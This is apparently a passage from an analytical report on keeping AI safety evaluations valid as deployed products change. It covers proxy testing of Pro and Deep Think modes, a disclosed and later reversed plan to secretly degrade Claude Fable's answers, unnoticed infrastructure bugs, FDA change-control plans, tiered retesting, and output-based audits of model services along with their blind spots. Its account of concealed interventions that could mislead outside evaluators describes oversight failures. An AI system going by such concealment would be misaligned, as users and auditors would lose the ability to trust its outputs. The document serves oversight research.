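### Modes that use more computing power

OpenAI's Pro modes and Google's Deep Think pursue several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI has usually relied on the standard model's results for Pro. It referred o3-pro's users to the o3 card. It reasoned in the *GPT-5 System Card* that GPT-5's Pro mode was the same model with parallel computing, so the existing results were "strong proxies". It made an exception for biology because the standard model was already near a danger threshold in that area.

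OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how closely the proxy, standard GPT-5.5, matched GPT-5.5 Pro on two tests. On a test of hands-on biological knowledge, the standard model scored below the expert baseline of 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%. On biochemistry questions, the standard model scored 32.32% and Pro scored 39.26%. Neither gap affected OpenAI's decision, because the company was already treating GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology. A gap of about seven points would matter for a model just below a threshold, so a developer can rely on a proxy only if the standard model's result is far from the threshold.

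Critics still wanted separate results. Parv Mahajan and a co-author noticed the issue when they accidentally tested GPT-5.2 Pro on biology questions instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. The tests cost $6,000, and Pro did much better. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, they objected that GPT-5.4 Pro had no published safety tests of its own, though it was probably the best model in the world at several risky tasks. They thought the model was very unlikely to be catastrophically dangerous, but argued that omitting it from the card gave researchers a false picture of current risks.

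A commenter replied that Pro was probably just a scaffold, and that OpenAI seemed to regard any scaffold on a safe model as safe. That follows only if the original tests elicited at least as much from the model as the new scaffold does. The same discussion quotes Miles Brundage, who complained about o3-pro that "the model isn't the only thing that matters" in a system card. He accepted that OpenAI might have good reasons to skip a full assessment but wanted it to say so. The commentator thezvi was less concerned about GPT-5.5 Pro and thought it was usually fine to test Pro only where the difference matters.

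Google's practice has varied. In August 2025, Google DeepMind published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* and ran full evaluations because of "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think reached an early warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google added safeguards before release. Deep Think had also received extra training, so more computing power may not explain the whole difference.

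In February 2026 Google released a much stronger version of Deep Think without safety results. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google argued that its safety framework did not require them for this upgrade, but said it had run extra tests and would publish the results soon. The post called both the argument and the delay unacceptable.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the results of Google's full set of dangerous-capability tests. Google ran them mainly on Deep Think, so the stronger mode stood in for the weaker one. This is safer than the reverse if more computing power always helps, but in cybersecurity it didn't. Google tested both modes there and found that Deep Think did considerably worse after accounting for cost, and no better even at high budgets. Google retests at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability,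 though a developer can't detect a jump without running some tests first.

### Claude Fable's hidden degradation

A developer can also change a model's behaviour only for selected requests. Anthropic's terms of service ruled out using Claude Fable to develop frontier language models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the system card that Anthropic published on 9 June 2026 disclosed that if a classifier detected such use, Anthropic would enforce the rule by making the model's answers worse without telling the user. It could do this by altering the prompt, adding small trained adjustments to the weights, or using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction.

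After a public outcry, Anthropic reversed the decision. When the classifier flags such a request, Claude Opus 4.8 now answers instead of Fable, and the user can see the switch.

Forethought points out that the original plan conflicted with Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Under the constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or be open about not doing so. Anthropic had trained the model towards this standard and then planned to make the product violate it. A company could use the same methods to make an honest model less honest on a sensitive subject, or to make it favour a political party when talking to a particular group of users. It could introduce and withdraw such a change quickly, and few outsiders would notice.

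Forethought therefore wants companies to pledge not to use hidden interventions of this kind, and to disclose other conditional changes prominently. It also suggests a "system spec" covering the whole product, as a constitution or model spec now covers the model. An employee who found a violation would then have a clear standard to cite when reporting it. Forethought accepts that a pledge gives only weak protection until outsiders can verify it.

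The best argument for secrecy is that visible refusals help misusers, who can reword a request until the refusals stop. That supports keeping the classifier's exact rules secret, but it is a poor reason to give customers bad answers without warning. A customer flagged by mistake might build on a faulty answer. The hidden version could also have distorted safety research, because an outside evaluator testing whether Fable could do AI research might have triggered the classifier and attributed the low score to a limit of the model.

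### Changes nobody intended

A duty to retest after a change only helps if someone knows about the change. The best-documented case of unnoticed changes is the three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for longer inputs. According to Anthropic, about 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

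Anthropic responded by promising to run quality tests continuously on the live service. The same could work for safety, but a daily average might hide a fault that affects only some requests. If requests sent to the wrong server had received a harmful answer 2% of the time instead of 1%, the overall rate would have been only 1.16% even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted. A test with 1,000 requests would have found about 12 harmful answers instead of 10, a difference that looks like chance. Testing each type of server separately would make such a fault easier to find.

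Tests can also be faulty. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original test. The published scores were wrong even though the product had not changed.

### Changes agreed in advance

US regulation of AI medical devices offers a way to settle what a change requires before anyone makes it. A company normally needs the FDA's permission to change such a device significantly. Since Congress passed a law in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

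- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks and how the company will release the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for eye disease in photographs from one camera, and expects to support a second. Its plan could require a test on 2,000 photographs from the new camera, with a detection rate no more than 2 percentage points below the rate for the first camera. The company could release the update under the plan only if the program passed. Detecting a different disease would change the device's intended use, so the company would need to submit a new application.

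A change control plan is written for one product, unlike the FDA's SUPAC levels, which apply to tablets in general. The company writing the plan also has to set the pass mark before it sees any results.

The developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, could publish a similar plan with its model card. The plan might allow 8-bit weights in Heron Code if the compressed version passed a stated non-inferiority test. But an eye-disease program has one job and a correct answer for every photograph, while Heron has thousands of uses, so its developer would be more likely to leave an important behaviour out of the protocol. The plan would therefore need an expiry date or regular broader tests.

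### Three levels of testing

A general scheme could sort changes into three levels. At Level 1, the developer only records the change and its date in a public log. At Level 2, it runs a short equivalence test on the behaviours the change is most likely to affect, with margins fixed in advance. At Level 3, it repeats every evaluation that the change could affect, tries again to elicit the model's best performance, and writes new tests for anything new the product can do. The table sorts eight changes to Heron.

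| Change | Level | Reason | What would alter the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the greeting in the system prompt | 1 | Adds no instruction about safety, tools or length | Level 2 if the new wording also gives the model a persona |
| Raise the token limit from 5 million to 20 million after tests up to 50 million | 1 | Stays inside the tested range | Level 2 if only the capability tests went that high |
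| Replace 16-bit weights with 8-bit weights | 2 | Usually a small effect, occasionally a large one | Level 3 if the new version fails the short test |
| Tell the model to look for signs of harm | 2 | Such instructions can change scores substantially | Level 3 if the line replaces a filter |
| Close a hole in a filter | 2, after release | Waiting for a test would leave the hole open | Level 1 if the fix blocks a single known phrase |
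| Add a mode that runs several attempts in parallel | 2 | Same weights, but probably more capable | Level 3 if the model is just below a danger threshold |
| Add a web browser | 3 | A new way to act, and a new route for malicious instructions | Level 1 if the original tests included the browser |
| Train the model further under the same name | 3 | Any result may change | Level 2 if the training is brief and narrow |

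The first and last rows are the easiest to dispute. The prompt line that limited the length of Claude Code's answers also seemed harmless at first, so a cautious developer might put every prompt edit at Level 2. In the last row, "brief and narrow" is a guess about effects that nobody has measured yet. The placement of the parallel mode is also a judgement, since OpenAI and Google have treated similar modes differently.

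The developer makes these judgements first and has a commercial reason to choose a low level. A public log would let outsiders challenge its choices. To catch gradual drift, the developer should also run a Level 2 test every few months that compares the current version with the one originally tested, even if every change in between was at Level 1.

### The cost of shipping every week

Weekly Level 2 tests are practical for short questions. As calculated earlier, a half-point margin requires about 5,000 requests per test. That comes to about 260,000 answers a year, which software can collect and grade.

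Agent tasks cost more. At 10% churn and a margin of 5 points, a Level 2 test needs about 250 tasks. If each task costs $10 and the original version's results are already stored, one test costs $2,500 and weekly tests cost $130,000 a year, which is a small expense for OpenAI but a large one for a start-up.

Delays may be a bigger burden than the cost of testing. A harmless update has an 80% chance of passing a test of this size, so about 10 of 52 harmless updates would fail each year. Reducing that to between two and three would take about 440 tasks per test and nearly $230,000 a year. The developer could instead keep the smaller test and run it on a month's changes together. This would cut the yearly cost of that test to $30,000, but the developer would then have to work out which change caused a failure.

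Level 3 tests take too long to run every week. A team that ships weekly would have to save its larger changes for a few big releases a year, or test a wider range of configurations at the start.

### Checking which model a service runs

Customers can't see whether a company has followed such a scheme, but they can test whether a service still behaves like the original model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a method that uses only the text of the answers. The checker sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. If the two are the same, the service's answers should resemble the copy's answers as much as each source's answers resemble one another.

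To measure resemblance, Gao and colleagues line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same token. If *P* is the trusted copy and *Q* the service, the test statistic is

*D* = *S*(*P*, *P*) + *S*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2 · *S*(*P*, *Q*),

where *S* is the average share of matching positions between two answers from the sources in brackets. Suppose answers match at 40% of positions within the trusted copy's sample, 48% within the service's sample, and 36% across the two. Then *D* is 0.40 + 0.48 − 0.72, or 0.16. To find out whether chance could explain this value, the checker draws both samples from the trusted copy many times and records how often *D* comes out as large.

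In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as quantization or a hidden watermark in the text with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven services differed from the weights Meta had released, while fewer than one would be expected to do so by chance. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the output. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose services all passed, but the team shared no results with any of the companies before publication.

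A service can fail the test without being less safe, since a harmless watermark would cause a failure. A pass doesn't prove equivalence either, because a small sample may miss a real difference.

The method is especially weak against changes that affect only some requests. If a share *q* of requests goes to a different model, the average difference between the samples is *q* times what a complete switch would produce. Because *D* is a squared distance, it is *q*² times as large. For Anthropic's routing error at its worst, *q* was 0.16, so *D* would have been 2.6% of its value for a complete switch. The method would not detect a classifier like Fable's unless the checker's prompts triggered it.

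Closed models are harder to check because outsiders have no trusted copy for comparison. They can compare this month's answers with last month's, which may reveal a change but not whether the original service matched the model card. Other methods use more information than the text of the answers.

| Method | What the checker needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Track the probabilities of the first few tokens over time | A service that reveals them | Changes that other prompts trigger; whether a change is harmful |
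| Replay an answer with the same random seed | The weights and settings, and the seed from the provider | Requests the checker doesn't replay; changes small enough to look like rounding |
| Have a secure chip sign a record of the weights and code it loaded | Suitable hardware and the provider's cooperation | Filters and scaffolds that run elsewhere; unsafe behaviour of the correct model |
| Publish the test settings as runnable code | Access to the same service | Anything the provider changes on its own servers |

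Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a provider ran the stated calculation, without revealing the model's weights. The proofs were far too slow for language models when Gao and colleagues reviewed them. One system took 41 minutes to generate the proof for a single prediction by a small image classifier.

Evaluators with inside access can check things that no sample of a model's answers would show. A team with access like METR's at Anthropic could read the rules that trigger a classifier, compare the release log with the model card, and ask why a change counted as minor. It could also find a hidden intervention that affected one user in a million. But the team can't review every weekly release, it depends on staff to show it the right systems, and it may know no more than the staff do about an accidental fault. In 2025, for example, Claude's users complained about worse answers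 before Anthropic's engineers found the bugs that caused them.
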